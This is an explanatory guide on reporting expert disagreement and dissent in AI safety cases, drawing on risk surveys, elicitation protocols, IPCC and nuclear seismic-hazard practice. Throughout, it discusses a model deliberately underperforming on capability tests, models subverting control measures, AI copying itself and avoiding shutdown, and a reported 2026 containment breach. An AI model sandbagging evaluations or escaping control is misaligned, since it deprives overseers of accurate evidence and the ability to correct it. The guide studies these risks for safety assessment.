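# How to Report Expert Disagreement and Dissent in AI Safety Cases

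## Expert judgement in AI safety cases and three ways to report disagreement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, aircraft manufacturers and armed forces have written safety cases for decades, and some developers of advanced AI now include them in their safety policies. For AI, much of the support has to come from expert judgement, meaning a specialist's estimate or conclusion where data or tests do not settle a question. Specialists on AI risk disagree widely, often by a factor of ten or more, so the people writing a safety case have to choose how to report the disagreement. They can publish a conclusion that all the experts endorse, a single figure computed from the experts' answers, or the separate views and what follows from each.

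### What a safety case is and what it decides

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. At the time, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that a product followed prescribed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave a company little reason to assess the safety of its own system as a whole. In a safety case, the developer has to make that assessment and give convincing reasons to believe the system is safe, because the reader starts by assuming it is not.

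*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, which defines "safe enough"; the argument for why the system meets the objective; the evidence for that argument; and the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds. In the paper's example, anyone with a free online account can use a language model, and the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people build around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

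The developer writes the safety case, and a separate team inside the company or an outside reviewer then examines it. It then goes to a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, who usually gives a yes or no on whether to build, release, buy or license the system. In some industries the regulator both reviews and decides.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Engineers in older industries start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired, while AI researchers have mostly drafted theirs around release, based on tests of the finished model. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many. The objection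 matters for expert judgement because a developer who relies mainly on final tests also relies heavily on somebody's opinion of how good those tests were.

### Where expert judgement enters

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims that it could not help a beginner make a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, even if someone tries to misuse it. The developer's testers ask the model 200 questions about laboratory work. It answers 12 correctly, well below the developer's red line of 60.

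The score of 12 is data that anyone can check by rerunning the test. But the safety case also depends on the claim that a model with the dangerous ability would have scored above 60, which the score cannot establish. The questions may not resemble the problems a weapon-maker faces, or the testers may have prompted the model too poorly to get its best work. The model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The threshold of 60 may also be wrong. Each of these is a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Specialists can answer these defeaters only partly from data and must use judgement for the rest.

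*Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point in general terms. Failing to find danger counts as evidence of safety only if there is a further argument that the search was reliable. If a red team (people hired to attack the system's safeguards) finds nothing, the developer has to show that the team was skilled enough and had good reason to try hard.

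Safety cases can easily leave out the judgement that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of an AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reader sees a test result and a conclusion, but not the judgement that connects them or any sign of whether somebody disputed it. Buhl and colleagues allow for more openness in their illustration, where experts help to set the red lines and the evidence includes the experts' names, the method of consultation and its results.

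### How far expert views diverge

The AI Security Institute lists five questions on which researchers hold widely different views:

- Will sufficiently capable models try to subvert the measures that developers use to control them and to train them to behave safely?
- Can people supervise models more capable than themselves, with other AI models as assistants?
- Are formal or mathematical proofs of safety practical for the most advanced models? Some researchers consider them necessary, but most leading developers do not use them.
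- Will the performance of AI models level off before severe risks become possible?
- How much formal structure should a safety case have?

Some of these bear directly on the laboratory test. An expert who thinks that models of this kind do not try to subvert safety measures can take the score of 12 more or less at face value, but one who thinks they do has to ask whether the model failed the questions on purpose. There is more evidence now than in 2024. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, as mentioned in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Experts can still disagree about how often other models would do this and whether better safeguards would stop them. The institute sees the breadth of disagreement as a reason to publish draft safety cases early, so that outsiders can find flaws in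 them.

Surveys can measure how widely experts disagree. For the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees in February 2026 for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. Nine respondents chose 70 per cent or more.

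The respondents work on such risks for a living, which probably pushes the figures up. In the discussion beneath the results, one critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30 per cent of thinking in the field, so the spread across the whole field may well be wider. Some of the spread also comes from the wording. One respondent put the risk of extinction alone below 10 per cent and attributed most of the total risk to disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

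A broader group tended to give lower estimates, which also varied more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a similar question, with no end date, from a 2023 survey. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high estimates.

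Some summaries don't show how much the experts disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel polled in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. The summary gives only medians, and a median of 10 per cent could come from a panel that nearly agreed or from one that was deeply divided.

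### One panel, reported in three forms

In the earlier example of the model with the low test score, the developer asks eight specialists for the probability that the model has the dangerous ability and the tests missed it. The developer has set its decision threshold, the level of risk above which the release should not go ahead, at 5 per cent. The specialists' estimates are 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 and 30 per cent. The six with low estimates think the testers prompted the model thoroughly. The other two suspect that the model recognised the test and held back.

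A consensus statement is a conclusion that all members of a group agree to put forward as the group's own. All eight panel members could sign a sentence such as "The tests found no dangerous ability, and the developer should repeat them after any further training." Readers would learn what the whole panel accepts, but not that two members put the risk at 20 per cent or more, why they do, or whether the panel puts the risk above or below 5 per cent. The panel might also agree to call the risk "low", but that word would then cover estimates from 0.5 to 30 per cent.

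Supporters of consensus argue that a decision-maker can act on a shared conclusion, and that working towards one removes disagreement caused by misunderstanding. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the second reason for choosing the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Experts who differed only because they had misread a definition can correct their answers. The study, which covered 272 experts, used "consensus" in a narrower, statistical sense that did not require experts to endorse a common statement. At least 90 per cent of ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. When the experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to AI risks, 81 per cent of the items with a median of "extremely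 vulnerable" reached consensus, against 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

The developer could instead publish an aggregate, one number or probability distribution computed from several experts' judgements. The choice of formula affects whether the result exceeds the threshold, since the mean of the eight answers is 7.4 per cent, above the threshold, and the median is 2 per cent, below it. Either figure draws on the whole panel, and the decision-maker can compare it with the threshold or with the figure for another risk. Supporters argue mainly that a decision about acceptable risk needs a number, and that a stated formula treats every expert's answer by the same rule. However, an aggregate does not show the two clusters or the reasons behind them, and it can be a figure that no panel member believes, as 7.4 per cent is here.

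Real panels can disagree much more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 forecasters and specialists who were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, so the midpoint of about 10 per cent represents neither group's view.

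An aggregate also tends to lose its qualifications as people repeat it. Saeri and colleagues report a mean probability of 21.5 per cent that AI systems with dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as now. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars, or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms. The study's confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent shows only how precisely the sample estimates the mean, though a hasty reader could take it for the range of expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues note among their limitations that the experts "diverge sharply" on catastrophic outcomes. The University of Queensland's press release on the study, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), presented the panel means as what "experts believe". Axios opened its article with a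 "one-in-five chance" of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. The article credited the surveyed experts, but its opening sentence left out the assumption about current practices, the alternative measures of harm and the spread of opinion.

AI tools can add to the problem. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. He thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans. An author who asks a chatbot what experts think could easily mistake that narrow range for a settled view.

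A range report presents the differing views separately and shows what follows from each. For the imagined panel, it would show that six experts put the risk between 0.5 and 3 per cent because they trust the prompting, and that on their view the release meets the threshold. Two put it between 20 and 30 per cent because they suspect that the model held back, and on their view the release should wait until testers have ruled that out. The reader can see that the decision depends on whether the model held back. Supporters value the range report because it shows the decision-maker whether the conclusion depends on which experts are right.

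A range report leaves the decision-maker to choose which view to act on, perhaps with less knowledge than anyone on the panel. The decision-maker may then give a careless opinion the same standing as a careful one. A range report therefore needs some check that each view is technically defensible, meaning that it holds up against the available data, models and methods.

### Uncertainty within one expert, and dissent

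A wide spread in a panel's combined forecast can arise in two ways. Suppose the developer also asks how many months of outside improvement it would take before the model crosses the red line. On one panel every expert answers 12 months, with a standard deviation of 6. On another, half the experts say 6 months and half say 18, and each is almost certain. If all experts count equally, the variance of the combined forecast is

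total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

Both panels have a variance of 36, but the unsure panel's comes entirely from uncertainty within each expert and the divided panel's entirely from disagreement between experts. Both combined forecasts have a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of 6, so a reader who sees only those two figures cannot tell the panels apart. The difference matters because the unsure experts need more data, whereas someone has to ask the divided experts why they disagree. Both kinds of spread are large in practice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI.

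Disagreement between experts is easy to confuse with the uncertainty of each expert, but experts can give similar best guesses even when each has little confidence in their own. In the discussion of the February 2026 survey, one reader argued that it understated the variance in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and cited a forecaster whose 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 168 years apart. Another replied that this range showed one person's uncertainty, whereas the survey had collected many people's medians. The middle half of those medians, for AI able to automate more than 90 per cent of jobs, spanned only 2031 to 2036.

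A dissent is a recorded disagreement with a group's or an organisation's conclusion, with the reasons for it. On the panel of eight, the experts who estimated 0.5 and 3 per cent differ by a factor of six, but both estimates support the release and neither expert dissents. The two who estimated 20 and 30 per cent dissent if the panel recommends release and they record their objection. If they instead accept the recommendation, for instance because they expect monitoring to catch any misuse in time, the panel has two outlying estimates and no dissent.

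An expert whose risk estimate is near the middle of the panel's range can still dissent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent may think that a threshold of 5 per cent is far too lenient where mass casualties are possible, or may object that the people who designed the test also judged its quality. Saeri and colleagues make a related distinction between empirical disagreement, which better evidence could in principle resolve, and normative disagreement, such as over who ought to bear responsibility for a risk. An objection to the threshold is normative, and a developer who collects only probabilities will not learn of it.

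## Finding the source of a disagreement and stating what is agreed

Before a developer can report what specialists think, someone has to question them to find out why they differ. Risk analysts call the formal version of this questioning "expert elicitation." A sound procedure has five steps: defining the quantity to be judged, collecting each expert's judgement and reasons before the experts hear one another, letting them discuss their differences, collecting their judgements again, and keeping a record of both rounds.

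### Questioning the panel

Panel members often disagree because they are answering different questions. If the developer asks "Is the model dangerous?", each member has to decide what counts as danger, how skilled the user is and how far ahead to look. The developer could instead ask how likely it is that this model, with no further training and the best prompting anyone finds in the next twelve months, would answer more than 60 of the 200 laboratory questions correctly. A question is too vague if someone who knew every future fact would still have to ask what it means.

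Experts on a panel sometimes define the same term differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has met this problem often enough to address it in its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255, 2024). In one study of coolant leaks, panel members had different ideas of what "common cause failure" meant, so the officials who had commissioned the study joined the discussion to make sure the experts used the meaning required for the risk model.

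Each expert should write down an estimate and the reasons for it before learning anyone else's. Otherwise a senior or persuasive member can pull the others towards a figure without giving a technical reason, and nobody can tell afterwards how far apart the estimates were at the start. The NRC recommends asking about extremes first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to adjust it too little when they then consider extremes. If the quantity is the number of months before outside improvements carry the model across the red line, the interviewer first asks for a figure so high that the expert sees only a 1 in 100 chance of the true number exceeding it. The interviewer then asks the expert to suppose that the true number turned out to be 10 or 15 per cent higher than that figure, and to explain how that could have happened. An expert who finds a plausible explanation should raise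 the figure.

In the discussion, the experts take turns presenting and defending their estimates while the others ask what they assumed. The NRC suggests two or three minutes of silence after each presentation so that listeners can note where they disagree, without yet changing their own estimates. Panels also need some protection from whoever is paying for the work. The experts in the coolant-leak study felt pressure from the officials who joined in, and the NRC's usual remedy is to let observers speak only in a set period at the end of the day or the workshop. A developer's managers should probably follow the same rule when a panel is judging whether the developer may release a model.

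Each expert then confirms or revises their first estimate in private and gives a reason for any change. Suppose the specialist who began at 20 per cent lowers her estimate to 4 per cent. New transcripts of the model's reasoning may have persuaded her that it had not held back, or she may have been tired of being outnumbered. The estimates move closer together either way, but the panel learns something only in the first case. Readers can tell which happened only if the authors keep both figures and her reason.

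The NRC's sequence differs from this procedure in one way. Its experts first meet to examine the data and models, then give their individual judgements at a second workshop. An early meeting can remove differences that come from misunderstanding or from a paper somebody has not read, but it may also lead everyone to adopt one member's interpretation of the data. The NRC tries to limit this risk by keeping judgements out of the first workshop. A developer could get much of the benefit with less effort by sending every expert the same test results and answering their questions in writing before the first private round.

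### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers have developed several standard protocols from these steps. In Delphi, the anonymous method that Saeri and colleagues used, the experts never meet. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, see one another's answers without names, discuss them with a facilitator and answer privately again. Nobody asks them to agree, and the organiser usually averages the second-round answers.

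SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements and a discussion. The group must then agree on one probability distribution, which should represent what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing all the judgements and hearing the discussion.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Complete within the panel | For the estimates, though not for the speakers | None once the facilitator shows the judgements |
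| Discussion | In writing, through the organiser | Open, between two private rounds | Open, until the group settles on a distribution |
| Final result | A summary of the last round, such as the median and spread | Usually an average of the second-round estimates | One distribution that the group accepts |
| Who owns the result | Experts own their answers and the organiser owns the summary | Experts own their estimates and the organiser owns the average | The group as a whole |

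If somebody challenges the figure, a panel that used SHELF has to defend its distribution, whereas members of an IDEA panel can reply that they stand by their own estimates and that the organiser chose to average them. But a SHELF distribution does not prove that the members agree. The specialist who puts the risk at 30 per cent could accept a distribution centred on 5 per cent as what an impartial listener would conclude, and still believe the risk is 30 per cent. A safety case that relies on a SHELF distribution should therefore print the individual judgements next to it.

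Delphi best protects a junior employee who thinks a release is unsafe, but the other experts cannot question that person directly. IDEA is probably the best starting point for most safety cases because it allows open argument and its second round still shows where the experts disagree.

### What the authors should document

The NRC uses its panels to represent the centre, body and range of the technical community's views, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its credible extremes. It does not ask the panels to reach a consensus. The project team should ask the experts to confirm that it has recorded their judgements correctly, but should not push them towards agreement.

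The final report on an elicitation then has to cover a good deal:

- how the team ran the process, who took part, and why it left out or combined any steps
- all the data the panel considered, including data it did not use
- the key assumptions, and any models or calculations that shaped the judgements
- each technical question, with the resulting judgements, the reasoning behind them and the replies to peer reviewers
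- how the decision-maker will use the results, what may have biased them, and how long the panel expects them to remain valid

The last item may matter more for AI than for a power plant, because people can improve the prompts and software around a model within months.

The NRC is stricter about disagreement. The authors must preserve each expert's input, whatever method they use to combine the judgements. They must also explain how they treated outlying views, how those views affected the combined result, and whether the effect could change the intended use. If the judgements differ too widely for a single figure to represent them, the authors should document the basis for each significantly different view and supply each one as a separate result that analysts can use in their own calculations.

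Removing the two highest estimates from the panel of eight lowers the mean from 7.4 to 1.6 per cent. The developer's threshold of 5 per cent lies between the two means, so authors following the NRC's guidance would have to tell the decision-maker that the result depends on two experts and give those experts' reasons.

### Sorting disagreements by what would settle them

Once the specialists have written down their reasons, the authors can work out what would resolve each disagreement. Some disagreements are about definitions. One specialist may count a model as helping a beginner whenever its answer is correct, while another counts only help that the beginner could not find with a search engine. The organiser can usually resolve such a disagreement by rewriting the question. Other disagreements are about evidence, perhaps because one specialist has read transcripts that the rest have not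 seen. Sharing the transcripts may be enough, but if nobody has the relevant data, somebody has to run another test.

Disagreements over causal models are about how things work. Two specialists may read the same transcripts and still disagree about whether a model that recognises a test will deliberately do badly on it. Discussion seldom settles this immediately, but it can help them agree on an experiment that would. A disagreement over values, such as what the threshold should be, may persist whatever the evidence. The panel can at least separate it from the technical questions and refer it to whoever has the authority to set the threshold.

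An organiser can often find the source by asking for conditional estimates. Take one specialist who puts the risk at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 20, and suppose that deliberate underperformance is the only way the tests could have missed the ability. The organiser asks each of them how likely it is that the model held back, and how likely it is to have the dangerous ability if it did. Their answers might be

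first specialist: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

second specialist: 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20

They both put the second factor at an even chance, so they disagree only about the first. The panel can now state something both accept, and the developer knows it should pay for a test of whether the model held back.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some evidence about which kinds of disagreement are common in arguments over AI. The study used language models to extract the premises behind opinions on AI risk from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find incompatible claims, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about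 current facts and 11 per cent about values, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions.

One of their pairs consists of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The comparison found seven points of conflict, three of them roots:

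- whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technology, applies to risks that allow no second chance

The other four all derive from the first, so a panel organiser who spent a day on them would have been working on the wrong questions.

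Some apparent opponents did not contradict each other. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs of optimists and pessimists reached incompatible conclusions, but on AI's effects on human relationships only 26 per cent did. Safety case writers should check that two experts' conclusions are incompatible before presenting the experts as opponents.

These shares are only a rough guide for a safety case. Podcast guests speak to a general audience, and most of them never had to answer one another. Language models did the sorting, although two human coders checked the arguments extracted from thirty speakers. Because speakers left their values unstated more often than their facts, the models had to infer 43 per cent of the value premises, compared with 9 per cent of the factual ones, so the method may have missed some conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that in a study by the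 Forecasting Research Institute, opponents who argued directly with one another for weeks also differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

### Two months of argument about AI risk

That study is the adversarial collaboration reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "sceptics" to work out together why they disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic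 spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The groups hardly converged. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so the discussion changed the group's views less than it appears from the table. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

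The participants also searched for cruxes, which were questions with an answer due by 2030 that would move people's estimates for 2100. The study measured how far an answer would move someone. As an illustration, a concerned participant at 25 per cent might see a 20 per cent chance that the answer is yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent and a no would raise it to 29.7. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present estimate:

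0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

An expert may be able to say that the answer to a question would change her view a lot, even though she can't predict in which direction. The question will narrow a disagreement only if its possible answers would also bring the two sides closer together on average.

The best question of this kind was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, while the concerned would worry less if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, an answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. The rest of the disagreement came from longer-term expectations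 and general views of the world. Most sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly. The concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The discussion still produced findings that a panel could report. The median member of each group thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The groups also gave similar median probabilities for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being: 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

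The organisers had chosen their 22 participants because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. The question was also unusually hard to settle, since it reaches to 2100 and nobody can test an answer soon. A safety-case panel has better prospects, because it is easier to investigate whether a particular model held back on a particular test. But other studies have found similarly little movement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament by the same institute, in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports responses from scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. When asked whether anyone had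 changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

Some of the same researchers returned to the collaboration in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has since polled a different, broader panel, so its figures cannot show whether the original participants have changed their minds. The new panel's estimates depended on the assumed pace of progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2 per cent if it is slow. Experts and superforecasters were fairly close on the chance of a smaller event, causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, with medians of 62 and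 70 per cent. A panel that disagrees widely about the worst outcome may still agree on a good deal about lesser ones.

### The case for a joint conclusion, and the ice sheets

A joint statement can be useful even when experts have talked for two months and barely changed their views. A decision-maker who receives eight separate opinions can pick the most convenient one and cite its author, and nobody on the panel has to answer for the choice. A consensus statement gives the decision-maker one conclusion, for which every member is accountable. If the panel advises against releasing the model, a board that wants to release it anyway has to overrule the whole panel openly.

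Drafting a joint statement is also useful in itself. An expert who only submits an estimate can ignore an awkward argument, but one who needs seven other signatures has to answer it or change the text. A panel that must agree on a sentence about deliberate underperformance will probably examine the subject more closely than eight people who each fill in a form. Closer examination doesn't guarantee more accurate estimates. The NRC's guidance cites a review by the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, which found that methods based on interaction between experts performed about as well as mathematical formulas for combining their estimates. Accountability and scrutiny are therefore stronger arguments for consensus than accuracy.

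The best-known criticism comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses research in reports that large teams of authors must agree on. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argues that because the science had established its general credibility, governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, so policymakers fix on the published numbers and may overlook more extreme possibilities that the process has excluded or played down. Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, and IEEE Spectrum introduced an interview with him by noting that IPCC authors sometimes leave out hotly disputed items to get their main points across.

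Sea level was the main example. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The 2007 range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the authors thought the available models were too weak to support an estimate. Anyone who compared the upper figures could have concluded that scientists had become less worried about the worst case, although the newer range excluded the process they understood least.

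*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, replied to the criticism that it was misleading to suggest a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC authors to understate the risk. The 2007 summary did mention the omission. It added that faster ice flow could raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres and that the IPCC authors could not exclude larger values. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the wish to agree influenced the choice of range. But people repeat a number more readily than the note beneath it, so readers can be misled whatever the authors' motives were.

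The IPCC handled the same problem differently in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. Alongside that range, it said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. Readers could therefore distinguish the range the authors agreed on from the higher rise they could not exclude.

A safety-case panel can easily repeat the mistake of 2007. All eight specialists may be able to estimate how much the model's score would rise with better prompting, because they have data on it, but disagree on how to model deliberate underperformance. If they publish only the part they can all estimate, the joint figure will be low and will leave out deliberate underperformance, the main reason two of them are worried.

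The philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that experts can speak jointly without hiding such differences. They think a group's authority depends on how well it deliberated, and that unanimity is poor evidence of good deliberation because members may have kept quiet or the organisers may have left critics out. They propose that members agree to let a position stand as the group's, even if some personally think it wrong, and that the group report the minority's opinion. The joint position gains credibility if people who still disagree with it confirm that the others heard and answered their arguments, since dissenters have no reason to flatter the majority.

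Opponents of a decision may use a published minority view to claim that the experts don't know, but a group that promises unanimity is more exposed, since one member who speaks out later discredits the whole statement. Beatty and Moore's proposal requires the minority to be satisfied with the hearing it received. If the two specialists on the panel of eight think that the chair cut them off, they should refuse to let the panel state the position in their name.

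### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a rough counterpart for AI to the IPCC reports. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around a hundred experts contributed to each full edition, and some thirty countries nominated members of an advisory panel. The writers summarise the evidence and do not recommend particular policies, so they can describe a disagreement without having to decide what to do about it.

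The interim version acknowledged that its contributors disagreed on many questions, large and small. One was whether developers could make rapid progress by enlarging and refining existing methods or would need new breakthroughs. This wording is useful because it identifies a disagreement about what would cause rapid progress, and readers can watch for evidence on either side.

The 2025 edition took a similar approach to loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. It first reported broad agreement that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, then described how experts differed about the following years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition describes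 the labour market in much the same way. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect automation to reduce employment and wages significantly.

These passages are more useful than a single agreed adjective such as "moderate", because the reader learns what everyone accepts and where opinions divide. However, "some experts" could mean three people or fifty, "implausible" gives no probability, and what one expert calls "modest" another may call "likely". This wording is enough for a government that wants an overview, but not for a board that has to compare a risk with a 5 per cent threshold. A safety case should therefore give, for each position, the number of experts who hold it, the probability they assign and why they disagree with the others.

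### When a consensus statement is accurate

A consensus statement is accurate when every member's recorded judgement supports it. Whoever writes the statement can check this only if the judgements were collected privately before drafting began. If the statement puts the risk below 5 per cent and one member's last private estimate was 20 per cent, either the statement is inaccurate or that member changed her mind, and the file should show which. Members must also understand the words the same way, so a statement that uses "low" should give the range of probabilities the word covers.

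The statement has to include the disputed factors that could change the decision, even if the panel can agree only that it doesn't know how large they are. It should make clear whether members believe the conclusion or merely accept it as the group's position. Members must also be able to refuse to sign without harming their careers, which in many organisations requires a formal channel for dissent.

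The panel of eight could meet these conditions with a short text:

> All eight members agree that the tests found no dangerous ability and could not have detected one if the model deliberately underperformed. They disagree about how likely it is that the model did so. Six put the probability that the tests missed a dangerous ability at 0.5 to 3 per cent, and two put it at 20 to 30 per cent. The developer's threshold is 5 per cent. All eight recommend a further test designed to show whether the model held back.

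## Deciding which views are technically defensible: the method used for earthquake hazards

A board that reads the panel's statement learns that two of the eight specialists put the risk at 20 to 30 per cent, but not whether their reasoning is sound. Somebody has to examine each view before the report includes it. If the examiners are too lenient, a badly reasoned estimate can change the decision, and if they are too strict, a majority can discard a view because it is inconvenient. Seismologists who assess earthquake hazards for nuclear plants faced this problem in the 1980s and have had a written procedure for it since 1997.

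### Two studies of the same nuclear sites

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Analysts combine two models. The source model covers where earthquakes can start, how large they can be and how often they happen. The ground-motion model gives the shaking at the site from an earthquake of a given size and distance. For nuclear plants, the shaking that usually contributes most to the risk has an annual frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Nobody has records long enough to measure frequencies that low, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement.

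In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by power companies, each completed such an analysis for nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The two analyses had 56 sites in common. According to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2117, 2012), Livermore's mean hazard estimates were systematically higher than EPRI's in the frequency range that matters most.

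The two organisations had used their experts differently. Livermore sent questionnaires to one panel on earthquake sources and another on ground motion. It gave each expert the data they asked for, kept the answers anonymous and held no workshops. EPRI put a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist in each of its teams, gave every team the same database and held workshops on rival hypotheses. Its project staff dealt with ground motion. Nobody had yet written guidance on such procedures, and few people expected the choice of procedure to affect the results much.

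One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates far outside the range of the other four, and these had a large effect on the mean, as the two highest estimates do on the panel of eight. But the outlier did not explain the whole gap. Livermore largely dealt with that problem in a follow-up study in 1993, which used a composite ground-motion model, and its hazards were still higher than EPRI's. The NRC and the US Department of Energy found that an important part of the difference came from how Livermore's experts on earthquake rates had described their uncertainty. Seismologists usually assume that

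log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a sets the overall level of activity, and b determines how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. The experts' answers had left out the correlation between a and b.

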